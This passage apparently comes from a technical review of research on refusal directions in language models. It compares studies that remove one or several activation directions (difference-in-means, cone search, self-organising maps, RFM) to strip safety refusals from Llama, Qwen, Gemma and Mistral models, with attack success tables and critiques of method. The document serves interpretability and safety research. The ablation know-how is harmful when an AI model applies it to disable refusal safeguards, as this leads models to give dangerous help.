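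Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations, at every layer considered. Write x⁽ˡ⁾ for the normal activation at layer l, and x⁽ˡ⁾[−s] for the activation when s is ablated there and at all earlier layers. Then r and s are representationally independent if, for every such layer,

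cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾[−s], r)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, s) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾[−r], s)

Because the condition covers many layers, it catches indirect effects like the one in the example. In practice, the loss includes the squared differences between the two sides, so the search only approximates independence. The team leaves out the last layers, where the constraint would restrict the model's output too much. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that still affected refusal and was nearly independent of the standard direction, in that changing either one barely changed how strongly the other was present.

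Two directions can be independent under this definition and still influence the same decision. Ablating either one makes refusal less likely, so their effects must converge somewhere before the output.

### Removing independent directions together

The team repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the standard direction and of all those already found. The later directions were weaker, but still removed more refusal than random ones. The first had a success rate of about 36%, compared with 53% to 80% for the standard direction across the seven models. (The team also tested whether changes to the prompt can suppress this direction, an experiment that belongs with prompt jailbreaks.)

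In the joint test on Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each independent direction the team removed, but it passed the rate for removing the standard direction alone only once they had removed four. Gains diminished after that. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did no better than removing one, so the improvement does not come simply from removing more refusal directions.

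Gemma 2 2B refused less when an independent direction was removed, even though each of these directions was chosen so that removing it would leave the standard direction's presence nearly unchanged. The standard direction therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether the model refuses.

The result does not show synergy, however, because independent chances of success would produce a similar curve. Wollschläger and colleagues describe the gains as additive. Gemma 2 2B answered 2.5% of the requests without intervention. If removing any one of four directions raised that to 36%, and the directions acted independently, the expected rates would be 58% for two together, 72% for three and 82% for four. Those gains also shrink with each added direction, and the rate for four also exceeds the standard direction's 78.6%. The actual later directions were weaker than the first, so the expected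 rates are probably lower. Testing for an interaction would require each direction's separate rate on this model.

The experiment also doesn't show whether combining the independent directions with the standard direction works better than using the standard direction alone, because it only compares the standard direction with a set that excludes it. Testing the combination would show directly how much refusal the independent directions account for beyond the standard one.

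The result of the joint test on Gemma may also partly reflect general damage to the model. Random ablations on Qwen3 1.7B showed that this is a concern for a model of about the same size, and the Gemma test has no matched set of random directions for comparison. The failure of the extra difference-in-means directions is weak evidence against general damage, because those directions probably overlap, and removing several of them may disturb the model less than removing the same number of independent ones.

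Even a clear result from the joint test might not carry over to another model of the same size, because the number of refusal directions may depend on how developers train refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links these directions to the first words of the refusals used in training. When the openings are nearly all alike, training changes the activations along only a few directions. More varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, which weakens attacks that ablate one of them.

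### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues checked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They collected eleven kinds of prompts, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice the model is not qualified to give, requests with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat it as human. For each kind, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

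On Gemma, the cosine similarities between refusal directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles, at −0.06. When the team recomputed directions from fresh prompts of the same kind, the average cosines were above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds. Topic does not fully explain them either, since each kind of refusal covers many subjects.

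The team tested the directions by steering the models towards refusal on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the highest strength on Gemma, each of the eleven directions made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. This is the main evidence that the directions act as a single control, but it is weaker than it looks because refusal rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences between directions to show.

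The results at lower strengths are more informative. At one intermediate strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ran from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. Some directions therefore have more effect per unit of steering, which is compatible with a shared trade-off. The fairer comparison is between strengths that cause equal over-refusal:

| Direction | Relative strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
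|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1 | 98% | 66% |
| Over-refusal | 1 | 95% | 65% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 2 | 100% | 66% |

Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, and at that sample size these rows are close enough to support Joad and colleagues. But refusal of harmful prompts is near its maximum in all three rows, which leaves little room for them to differ. Gemma's over-refusal rate also starts at 50% by construction, yet it was only 20% to 29% under the weakest steering towards refusal. This drop is unexplained, and something besides the steering may have changed between those runs.

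Steering with sparse autoencoder features kept refusal rates further below the maximum, and there the trade-offs look less alike. At an intermediate strength, the direction for inappropriate topics led Gemma to refuse 77% of harmful prompts and 49% of harmless ones. The direction for unsupported tasks led it to refuse both groups at nearly the same rate, 58% and 56%. These are extreme cases from a set of eleven, and chance probably exaggerates the gap, but "nearly identical" is too strong a description of the whole range.

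The directions differ more clearly in the style of refusal they produce. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as human, every refusal they classified cited the model's own nature or limits. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the replies treated plainly harmful requests as unclear. The styles were less distinct on Llama.

The team attributes the shared effect to shared features. They ranked Gemma's sparse autoencoder features by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. But this measure may not be very sensitive. The incomplete-request and over-refusal directions are almost at right angles, yet their lists for the layer used in steering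 share 849 features. If many features in such long lists hardly distinguish refusal from compliance, a large overlap is weak evidence that the directions share the features that cause refusal.

### What remains when one direction is gone

Ablation separates the kinds of refusal much better than steering does. Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety refusals, then measured how many requests of each kind the models still refused.

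| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Impossible to determine | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Gemma had refused all of these requests before the ablation, so its column shows a drop from 100%. The team tested Llama and Qwen on the same requests, whether or not those models had refused them before, so their columns show only how often they refused afterwards. Even so, removing the safety direction nearly eliminates refusals of hate speech and crime in all three models, but usually leaves a substantial share of non-safety refusals in place. The first two rows matter most for a jailbreak. If a model stops admitting that it can't see an attached picture, it may invent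 what is in it, which is a fault but doesn't give the user dangerous help.

Joad and colleagues also report that one direction built from a mixture of prompts suppresses refusal broadly, which would support a large shared component. In their summary, they say that a direction built from prompts sampled in turn from all eleven kinds turned 81.1% of refusals on Gemma, 69.5% on Llama and 87.1% on Qwen into non-refusals. But their detailed results list those figures for directions built in other ways. The Gemma and Llama figures match the best of five directions computed from prompts they had filtered for clear refusals, and the Qwen figure matches a direction built from a single collection, WildGuardMix.

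| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompts from each of the eleven kinds, average of five draws | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Prompts filtered for clear refusals, average of five draws | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |
| Selected WildGuardMix prompts | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

A single direction can thus suppress many refusals, but mixing kinds of refusal is not a reliable way to find it. On Qwen 7B, the result for the evenly mixed direction ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% across the five random draws. Suppression also varies by kind of refusal. On Gemma, directions from the filtered prompts removed 96.2% of refusals in the safety and professional-advice group, but only 35.0% of those based on missing information or the model's limits.

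The choice of prompts also complicates the finding that directions from one kind of refusal rarely affect the others. On Gemma, none of the eleven directions removed more than 14.1% of refusals in the mixed test. One, from 32 WildGuardMix prompts, removed 1.8%, while a direction from another selection of 32 prompts in the same collection removed 75.8%. Because both came from the same source, separate mechanisms are unlikely to explain the gap. An unlucky choice of prompts can evidently make a direction almost useless for ablation, which may be why some of the other ten failed.

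### Several inputs to one decision

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because adding a signal tests whether it can cause refusal, while removing one tests whether a particular refusal depends on it. For example, a model might sum its reasons for refusing into one score and refuse when the score exceeds 10. A request for help with a crime might add 14 through a safety signal, and a request to transcribe a missing recording might add 12 through a capability signal. Raising either signal by 15 on a harmless prompt would cause a refusal, so steering makes the two look like one control. Removing the safety signal would lower the crime request's score to 0 but leave the transcription request's at 12, so ablation shows that the controls are separate. If a request triggered both signals strongly enough for each to exceed 10 alone, the model would keep refusing until both were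 removed.

Representational independence is also consistent with a single control, since independent directions can be inputs to the same decision to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues show that a model can have several such inputs. Their evidence justifies the phrase "multiple independent mechanisms" if it refers to the inputs, but not if it means that each mechanism makes its own decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues provide decent evidence that different inputs can affect the same decision, but their ablations count against refusal having only one internal component.

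*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* also supports the idea that refusal has separate inputs. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself are about 75° apart. Ablating components aligned with each direction selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. The angle is similar in the 2B version (a cosine of 0.28, or about 74°), so the separation does not seem limited to one size of Gemma.

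Researchers still dispute whether removing several directions reduces refusals of harmful requests more than removing one good direction. Joad and colleagues never removed two of their directions together, so their steering results can't rule out an added effect. Their ablations suggest there may be little left to gain on Gemma 2 9B, where removing one direction already eliminated refusals of hate speech and crime. A useful test would take requests that are both harmful and beyond the model's abilities, and remove the safety direction alone, the capability direction alone, and both together. If either signal can cause a refusal without the other, removing both should reduce refusals of these requests by much more than the two separate reductions added together. This extra reduction should almost disappear on requests that trigger only one signal.

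### Smaller directions that feed a dominant one

A different method also suggests that refusal has several inputs. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied what changes inside Llama 3.1 8B when further training teaches it to refuse jailbreak prompts. This training lowered the average StrongREJECT score across the paper's jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05.

They compared the activations for the same prompts before and after training, and found the matrix W and offset b that best predict one from the other:

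x_after ≈ W x_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I captures the change apart from a constant shift. A singular value decomposition splits W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. This method needs no labelled pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but it can only find what the extra training added or strengthened, and would miss any recognition of harm that the model already had.

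Under one of the team's two training methods, one direction accounted for almost all of the change in the first ten layers. More directions became important towards the 20th layer. The largest, which the team calls the dominant direction, predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing it eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse.

The smaller directions tracked the form of the prompt more than its harmfulness. One responded to fictional or hypothetical framing, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a demand that the response begin agreeably. This pattern is typical of PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. When Pan and colleagues removed this third direction, the model lost its learned ability to refuse PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks.

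They then suppressed most of the smaller directions at once, leaving intact the dominant direction and any that correlated strongly with harmfulness. The activations shifted along the dominant direction in later layers, and the model refused less. This is good evidence that directions at right angles can feed into a common one. The experiment did not test for synergy, because the team did not compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

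The activation shifts also raise a doubt about why suppressing the smaller directions worked. Rewording harmful prompts to avoid the words that had triggered refusal moved their activations closer to those of harmless prompts, as one would expect if the model no longer recognised the requests as harmful. Suppressing the smaller directions moved the activations away from those of harmless prompts, so the model was evidently not just mistaking harmful prompts for harmless ones. Removing so many directions may have pushed its activations into a range that training never covered. Pan and colleagues checked that the model kept its general abilities, but suppressing an equal number of random directions would test this explanation more directly.

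The rewording experiment better supports the idea that the smaller directions partly represent familiar attack formats. After training on 80 examples of each jailbreak, the model let through 12% of PAIR prompts, down from 82% with no examples. For reworded prompts, the rate fell only from 77% to 42%. Some of what the model learned evidently depended on particular wording, so at least some of these directions are narrow defences that exist alongside a more general refusal signal.

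## Removing several overlapping refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions that have little effect on one another. In a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Piras and colleagues instead removed several directions that overlap heavily. On some models, this worked much better than removing a single direction. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered 15% of harmful requests with one direction removed and 88% with several removed. However, they searched much harder for good sets of directions than for a good single one, which could account for part of the gap.

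### From one average to several

A difference in means summarises all harmful prompts by one average. If the prompts form clusters, that average may describe none of them well. Suppose again that each activation is two numbers, and that fraud requests average (10, 2), weapons requests average (2, 10) and harmless requests average (0, 0). With equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests, the harmful average is (6, 6), and so is the difference in means. Ablating that direction moves the typical fraud request to (4, −4) and the typical weapons request to (−4, 4), so both still differ from harmless requests. Whether the model still refuses depends on whether later layers respond to the remaining difference.

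Piras and colleagues find local averages with a self-organising map (SOM), a grid of nodes that each hold a vector of the same length as an activation. Training takes the activation x of one harmful prompt at a time. The node closest to x moves part of the way towards it, and that node's neighbours on the grid move less:

w_i ← w_i + α θ_i (x − w_i)

Here w_i is the vector at node i and α is the step size. The factor θ_i is 1 for the closest node and smaller for nodes farther away on the grid. After many steps, each node is near the average of the prompts in its region. Subtracting the harmless average from each node gives one candidate refusal direction per node. The team uses a single harmless average because harmless prompts produce more uniform activations.

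If the map has only one node, that node is always the closest, so it moves towards each prompt in turn. It settles near the average of the harmful prompts, and subtracting the harmless average then gives approximately the usual difference in means. Piras and colleagues prove that the node ends up within a small distance of the harmful average, and that this distance depends on α. If the step size instead falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each prompt comes up once, the node reaches the average exactly. For example, with three prompts at 4, 8 and 9, it moves from 0 to 4, then to 6, then to 7, which is their mean. The single direction is therefore a special case of the method. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra nodes matter for refusal.

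### One direction against several

The team tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One was a Mistral 7B model whose developers had trained it to divert its activations when harmful content appears. For each model, the team trained a 16-node map on 4,000 harmful prompts and computed the harmless average from 6,000 harmless ones. An automated search then chose combinations of two to seven directions based on their attack success on a validation set. The final test used 159 HarmBench requests and each model's default system prompt.

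The table gives attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages. The "optimised" column is for the best single direction the team found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

| Model | No ablation | One, difference in means | One, optimised | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 26 | 46 | 55 | 56 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 15 | 32 | 82 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
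| Qwen 7B | 43 | 81 | 83 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen 14B | 46 | 75 | 46 | 75 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 91 | 92 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 78 | 76 | 89 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 39 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B, defended | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 18 |

The best set beat both single directions on every model. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and the defended Mistral, the differences are far too large to be chance. On Qwen 7B, the best set got 140 answers and the standard direction got 129. That is a difference of 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +15 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The paper reports errors of less than 1 point for its rates, but these seem to reflect repeated judging of the replies, not the small number of requests.

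On most models, the growth slows early. Llama 3 gains 67 points between one direction and two, then only 6 more up to seven. Gemma 2 gains 54 points and then 3. The defended Mistral peaks at five directions and falls back to 18% at seven. Only Llama 2 keeps making large gains after two directions, rising from 8% with two to 55% with five, but the last two directions add only 4 points.

Piras and colleagues also compared their method with two automated prompt attacks, GCG and SAA, which tailor a string of characters to each request. Removing several directions did better on every model except Llama 3, where SAA reached 91%. The lead over SAA was sometimes small, as on Llama 2, where it was two requests out of 159.

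The unaltered Qwen 7B and 14B answered 43% and 46% of the requests in Piras and colleagues' tests, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured 7.0% and 9.5% on HarmBench. Something besides the choice of directions must differ between the two experiments. Piras and colleagues also say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues got by removing one direction from Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt. Removing one direction without that prompt reached 79.9% for Arditi and colleagues, while removing seven with the prompt in place reached 59% for Piras and colleagues. An attacker who can leave the prompt out may therefore do better with one direction than with seven and the prompt in place.

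### How much the search could explain

Piras and colleagues chose the standard single direction by computing one candidate per layer and keeping the one whose ablation most reduced the probability of refusal phrases. They took the sets of directions from that same layer, but also ran a search of 128 trials for each set size of two or three and 512 for each size from four to seven, a total of 2,304 trials per model. In each trial, they removed a different selection of directions, generated replies and had a judge score them.

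The advantage of the sets is probably not due to lucky validation scores, because the final test used separate requests. But a long search also finds directions that really are better, and a similar search might have improved the single direction too. Ablating each of the 16 local directions alone could easily have checked this with 16 extra trials per model, but the paper and its appendix do not report this test.

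On Gemma 2, the standard direction scored 39%, the optimised direction 92% and the best set of directions 96%. The optimised direction is the closest equivalent to a single direction found by search, and it accounts for most of the gap between the standard direction and the best set. The case for needing several directions on this model is therefore weak.

On Llama 3 the optimised direction reached only 32%, but the low single-direction scores may be specific to this set-up, since Wollschläger and colleagues got 79.7% with the standard direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an attack on the same model that reached 88.7% with Heretic, a tool that automatically searches over layers, strengths and directions. That paper lists Heretic among the single-direction methods, although the tool can also remove several directions. These figures make it plausible that much of the jump from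 15% to 88% came from a poor single direction, but they do not show that one direction is as good as seven, because the tests differ.

For Llama 2, the optimised direction is a doubtful comparison because the target answers used to find it may have been almost all refusals. Those answers come from the model after ablation of the standard direction, which produced no successes on Llama 2.

For their headline figures, Piras and colleagues also used the best number of directions for each model, apparently chosen by test score. If they had fixed the number at seven in advance, five of the eight figures would be unchanged and two would fall by about 1 point, but the figure for the defended Mistral would fall from 26% to 18%.

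The appendix gives Llama 2's validation score with four directions as 54.72%, which looks like a mistake because the main results give the same figure as its test score with five. The figure equals 87 out of 159, which fits the size of the test set. A copying error would explain this, but if the search scored any test requests, the final rates would be too high.

The paper's best evidence that removing more directions helps comes from comparisons with equal numbers of trials, because extra trials did not cause those gains. On Llama 2, attack success rose from 8% with two directions removed to 26% with three, using 128 trials each. It rose from 46% with four to 59% with seven, using 512 trials each.

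The results also hint at an interaction between directions on the percentage scale. The best pair found for Llama 2 succeeded on 7.5% of requests, the rate expected if each direction independently succeeded on about 3.8%. Seven such directions would together reach 24%, far below the observed 59%. The seven directions in the best set may individually be stronger than this, but if several were much stronger, the search over pairs would probably have found a better pair. The hint disappears on the log-odds scale. If the true baseline is 1% and each direction adds half the pair's log-odds gain, seven directions would reach about 94%, so a simple threshold could produce the observed rise without any interaction.

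*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares difference-in-means removal and SOM removal more fairly, on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each method gets the same nominal budget of 100 trials, the same prompts and the same limit on how far the edit may change the model's first word. The paper leaves open whether several directions need to be removed, arguing that refusal could occupy several dimensions even if removing one is enough to stop it.

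### Removing overlapping directions in turn

The number of directions is also an unreliable measure of how much the intervention removes. Piras and colleagues ablate the chosen directions one after another, and when the directions overlap, this leaves part of the activation in the space they span. For example, direction u could be (1, 0), direction v could be (0.5, 0.87), which is 60° from u, and the activation could be (1, 1). The activation's component along v is 1.37, so ablating v leaves (0.32, −0.18). Ablating u then leaves (0, −0.18), whereas projecting out both at once would leave (0, 0).

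The order of ablation also matters. Ablating u first and v second leaves (−0.43, 0.25), which is nearly three times as long as the vector left by the reverse order. Piras and colleagues therefore count different orders as different selections. Four directions can be chosen from 16 in 43,680 ways if order counts, compared with 1,820 if it doesn't. Seven directions can be chosen in about 58 million ordered ways, and 512 trials cover roughly one in 113,000 of them. When seven directions do worse than five, as on the defended Mistral, the search may have missed better selections.

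The team repeats the whole sequence after every layer, which reduces the leftover. In the example, each repeat cuts it to about a quarter, from −0.18 to −0.05 and then to −0.01. Each pass multiplies the leftover from two directions by the square of their cosine, so repetition works slowly when the directions are nearly parallel. With a cosine of 0.95, each pass leaves 90% of the leftover. Many pairs of directions in Qwen2.5 3B have cosines near 1, although some in Llama 3 8B are as low as 0.17. Each layer also adds new content to the residual stream, which gets only one pass before the next layer uses it.

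This makes the growth with the number of directions harder to interpret. A third direction could capture another part of the refusal signal, or it could remove what was left over from the first two. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by projecting out the whole span at once and checking whether the third direction still helps. Projecting out the span would also make the result independent of the order in which the directions are removed.

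Piras and colleagues offer a different explanation. As they removed more directions from Llama 2, the average distance of harmful prompts' activations from their mean fell from 5.85 to 1.25, and the distance between the harmful and harmless means fell from 8.82 to 2.18. They conclude that the model comes to represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. But the smaller gap between the means can't explain why removing several directions works better than removing one. A difference-in-means direction runs from one mean to the other, so ablating it alone closes the gap at the layer it comes from.

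The reduced spread is a more promising explanation because it measures variation that a single average misses. Across the eight models, the correlation between spread and attack success ranged from −0.83 to −0.98. But each correlation uses only seven points, and both quantities change as the number of directions grows. The defended Mistral is a counterexample, since removing two directions cut the spread of its harmful prompts from 17.11 to 1.48, yet only 16% of the attacks succeeded. Removing seven directions instead of five reduced the spread further, but the success rate fell.

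Less spread could also mean that the model has lost information about what the user asked for. The paper does not test general knowledge or reasoning, or check whether the altered models still answer harmless requests well. The appendix reports that the spread of harmless prompts also shrank, on Llama 3 from 1.32 to 1.04, so the ablation affects harmless prompts too. It also includes a reply from the defended Mistral that repeats itself and ends by restating the request as if it were an answer. The HarmBench judge decides only whether a reply counts as a success, so the success rates show little about how much removing the extra directions lowers the quality of replies.

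### Tests on newer reasoning models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* tests several directions without searching for the combination with the highest attack success. Its author, Thomas Winninger, mainly studied Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One of his methods, which closely resembles the SOM approach, groups harmful prompts by topic, computes a difference in means for each group and keeps the directions that overlap least.

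Winninger's own method, RFM, trains a flexible classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, then looks for the directions along which the classifier's output f changes fastest. It averages over the n training prompts:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f changes fastest at x. The main eigenvectors of M summarise these gradients. These eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, so they can be removed in any order. RFM removes the leading direction completely and the others in proportion to their importance in M.

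The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the edited models answered. Winninger also replicated the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues, but lacked the computing power to run it on the 14B model.

| Model | Method | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Topic groups | 45 | 63 | 91 |
| Qwen3 4B | Cone | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen3 4B | RFM | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | Topic groups | 2 | 22 | 37 |
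| Qwen3 8B | Cone | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | RFM | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | Topic groups | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3 14B | RFM | 6 | 17 | 19 |

On the 8B model, all three methods do better with five directions than with one. A longer search over combinations can't explain this, because Winninger chose the settings for RFM by how well its classifier separated the prompts. The 8B and 14B models also passed the random-direction control, though that is a weak test. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed stable on the 8B model after several ablations but dropped on the 14B for reasons Winninger could not explain.

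The choice of method still matters. With five directions from the cone search removed, the 8B model answered 34% of the requests, about half the rate with five from RFM removed. The rate also varied widely when a single direction was removed, from 2% to 23%, so a better single direction than any of these may exist.

On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, removing the standard single direction reached 80%. Removing five RFM directions reached 94%, but random ablation also weakened refusal on this model, so the gain may reflect general damage. Removing three RFM directions reached 72%, no better than the 73% from removing one.

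Winninger suggests that larger models represent refusal in more dimensions. The 14B result only partly supports this, because the model still gave no harmful answer to about four fifths of the requests after five directions were removed. Size alone can't explain that result, since Piras and colleagues reached 75% on the older Qwen 14B by removing one direction. In reasoning models, refusal may also depend on the chain of thought. Winninger computed the directions from activations before the model started to write, and lists this as a limitation.

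The extra directions may not represent refusal in the way the leading one does. Adding the leading direction to harmless prompts made Qwen3 8B refuse. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. Removing the later directions without the leading one was much less effective. The later directions may therefore help mainly in combination with the leading one, but Winninger would have to compare removing the leading direction alone, the later ones alone, and all of them together, on the same model and at matched strength, to show an interaction.

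The scores are uncertain. Winninger used two judge models, which agreed on 84% of replies, and he calls measuring refusal the study's main problem. He ran the models in a compressed 4-bit format to fit them on a laptop. Some of the prompts used to find directions came from HarmBench, as did the test requests, so the two sets may overlap.

The wording of training refusals and the length of training could explain why removing one direction is enough for some models but not for others of the same size. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* fine-tuned models on refusals with either 8 or 16 different openings. At its most effective point during training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by 37.5 with 16. In both cases, the attack was strongest around the time the model first reached its highest refusal rate, and weakened with further training.

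## Recognising harm and refusing as two separate signals

Piras and colleagues found the sets of directions they removed by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, a method that cannot separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues argue that harm and refusal are separate signals, which a model represents most clearly at different tokens. If they are right, an attack could weaken both the model's recognition of harm and its refusal, which differs from removing several refusal directions.

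### What the model's mistakes show

When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens that follow the user's text, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B. These tokens are the same for every request, so they carry no information about harm, yet some refusals depend on them.

The team then compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the formatting. Because harm and refusal usually coincide, the informative prompts are the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. The team averaged the activations of refused harmful requests (μ₁) and answered harmless requests (μ₂), and scored each mistake by which average it resembled more:

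s = cos(x, μ₁) − cos(x, μ₂)

If a token represents harm, answered harmful requests should score above zero and refused harmless ones below, with the signs reversed if it represents refusal. On average, the scores followed harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the end of the formatting, although in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers. Of the nearby tokens the team checked, the last instruction token was the only one where the scores followed harm for both kinds of mistake in all three models.

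The wrongly refused requests also show that a model can refuse without a strong harm signal. Llama 3, for example, refused a question about "strangling" options, a trading strategy. In Llama 2, the harmless requests it refused had low harmfulness scores, so something other than recognised harm must have triggered the refusals.

### Steering the two signals apart

Subtracting the two averages at each token gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity is only about 0.1 on Llama 2, but Zhao and colleagues computed both directions from much the same types of prompt, so some of the difference may come from the choice of token. Steering is a better test of whether the directions do different things.

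Adding either direction to harmless requests caused refusals. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2. The team suggests that recognising harm is not always enough to make a model refuse.

One experiment separated recognising harm from refusing by using a task in which recognising harm calls for agreement. After each request, the model was asked whether the request could cause harm and had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results were similar with other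 wordings of the question.

Adding the two directions pushes the answer in opposite ways, which is good evidence that they differ. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so the refusal direction might produce that word whatever the model's judgement. The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction throughout the prompt because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. That lack of effect fits the idea that refusal forms later, but the comparison now changes both the direction and the tokens it is added to.

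In a later replication, Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. But when he repeated the Llama test with random directions of equal size as a control, the harm direction reversed no judgements and pushed replies towards "safe". He therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result.

Harm may also be too varied for one direction to represent. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the equivalent average for refusal directions was 0.89. On requests from that category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" every time, but subtracting the average direction across all categories did so 52% of the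 time. An attack that weakens the harm signal along one direction may therefore leave much of it intact.

### Does one signal feed the other?

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether harm recognition drives refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for features that contribute to refusing seven categories of harmful request, and labelled those common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a random set 100 times as large. The labels are loose, because the team had picked all the candidates for their similarity to the refusal direction. Even so, the result shows that features tied to particular harms help activate those common to all seven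 categories.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, disabled the attention components most involved in refusal, then strengthened the harm signal. The replies became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0% at every strength tested, as expected if harm recognition leads to refusal through those components.

With the components working, adding the harm direction while models responded to ambiguous but innocent prompts had different effects on different models. Among the replies that took a prompt in a harmful sense, 93% on Mistral 7B and 94% on Qwen2.5 7B were refusals, compared with only 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama usually wrote the darker content and added a warning, perhaps because a grim story does not break its rules.

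Refusal also depends on inputs other than harm. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests and measured how far the refusal signal moved. Swapping only the part along the harm direction produced about a third of the effect of a full swap on OLMo-3 7B and 59% on Llama 3.1 8B.

### What the four conditions should look like

These results suggest a chain in which harm recognition feeds the refusal signal, which also has other inputs. In the simplest chain, harm is the only input, and the model refuses when

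harm signal × transmission > 3

where transmission is how strongly the harm signal is passed on. Suppose the harm signal is 8 and transmission is 1. Removing either one completely brings the product to 0, so removing both has no further effect. But halving either one leaves 4, and the model still refuses, while halving both leaves 2, and it answers. The same chain therefore makes the second change useless at full strength and essential at half strength.

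The table gives invented compliance rates for this chain and two alternatives.

| Arrangement | Neither | Harm signal weakened | Refusal signal weakened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, complete removal | 2% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chain, partial weakening | 2% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Separate contributions to one score | 2% | 20% | 15% | 68% |
| Either signal can cause refusal alone, complete removal | 2% | 4% | 3% | 90% |

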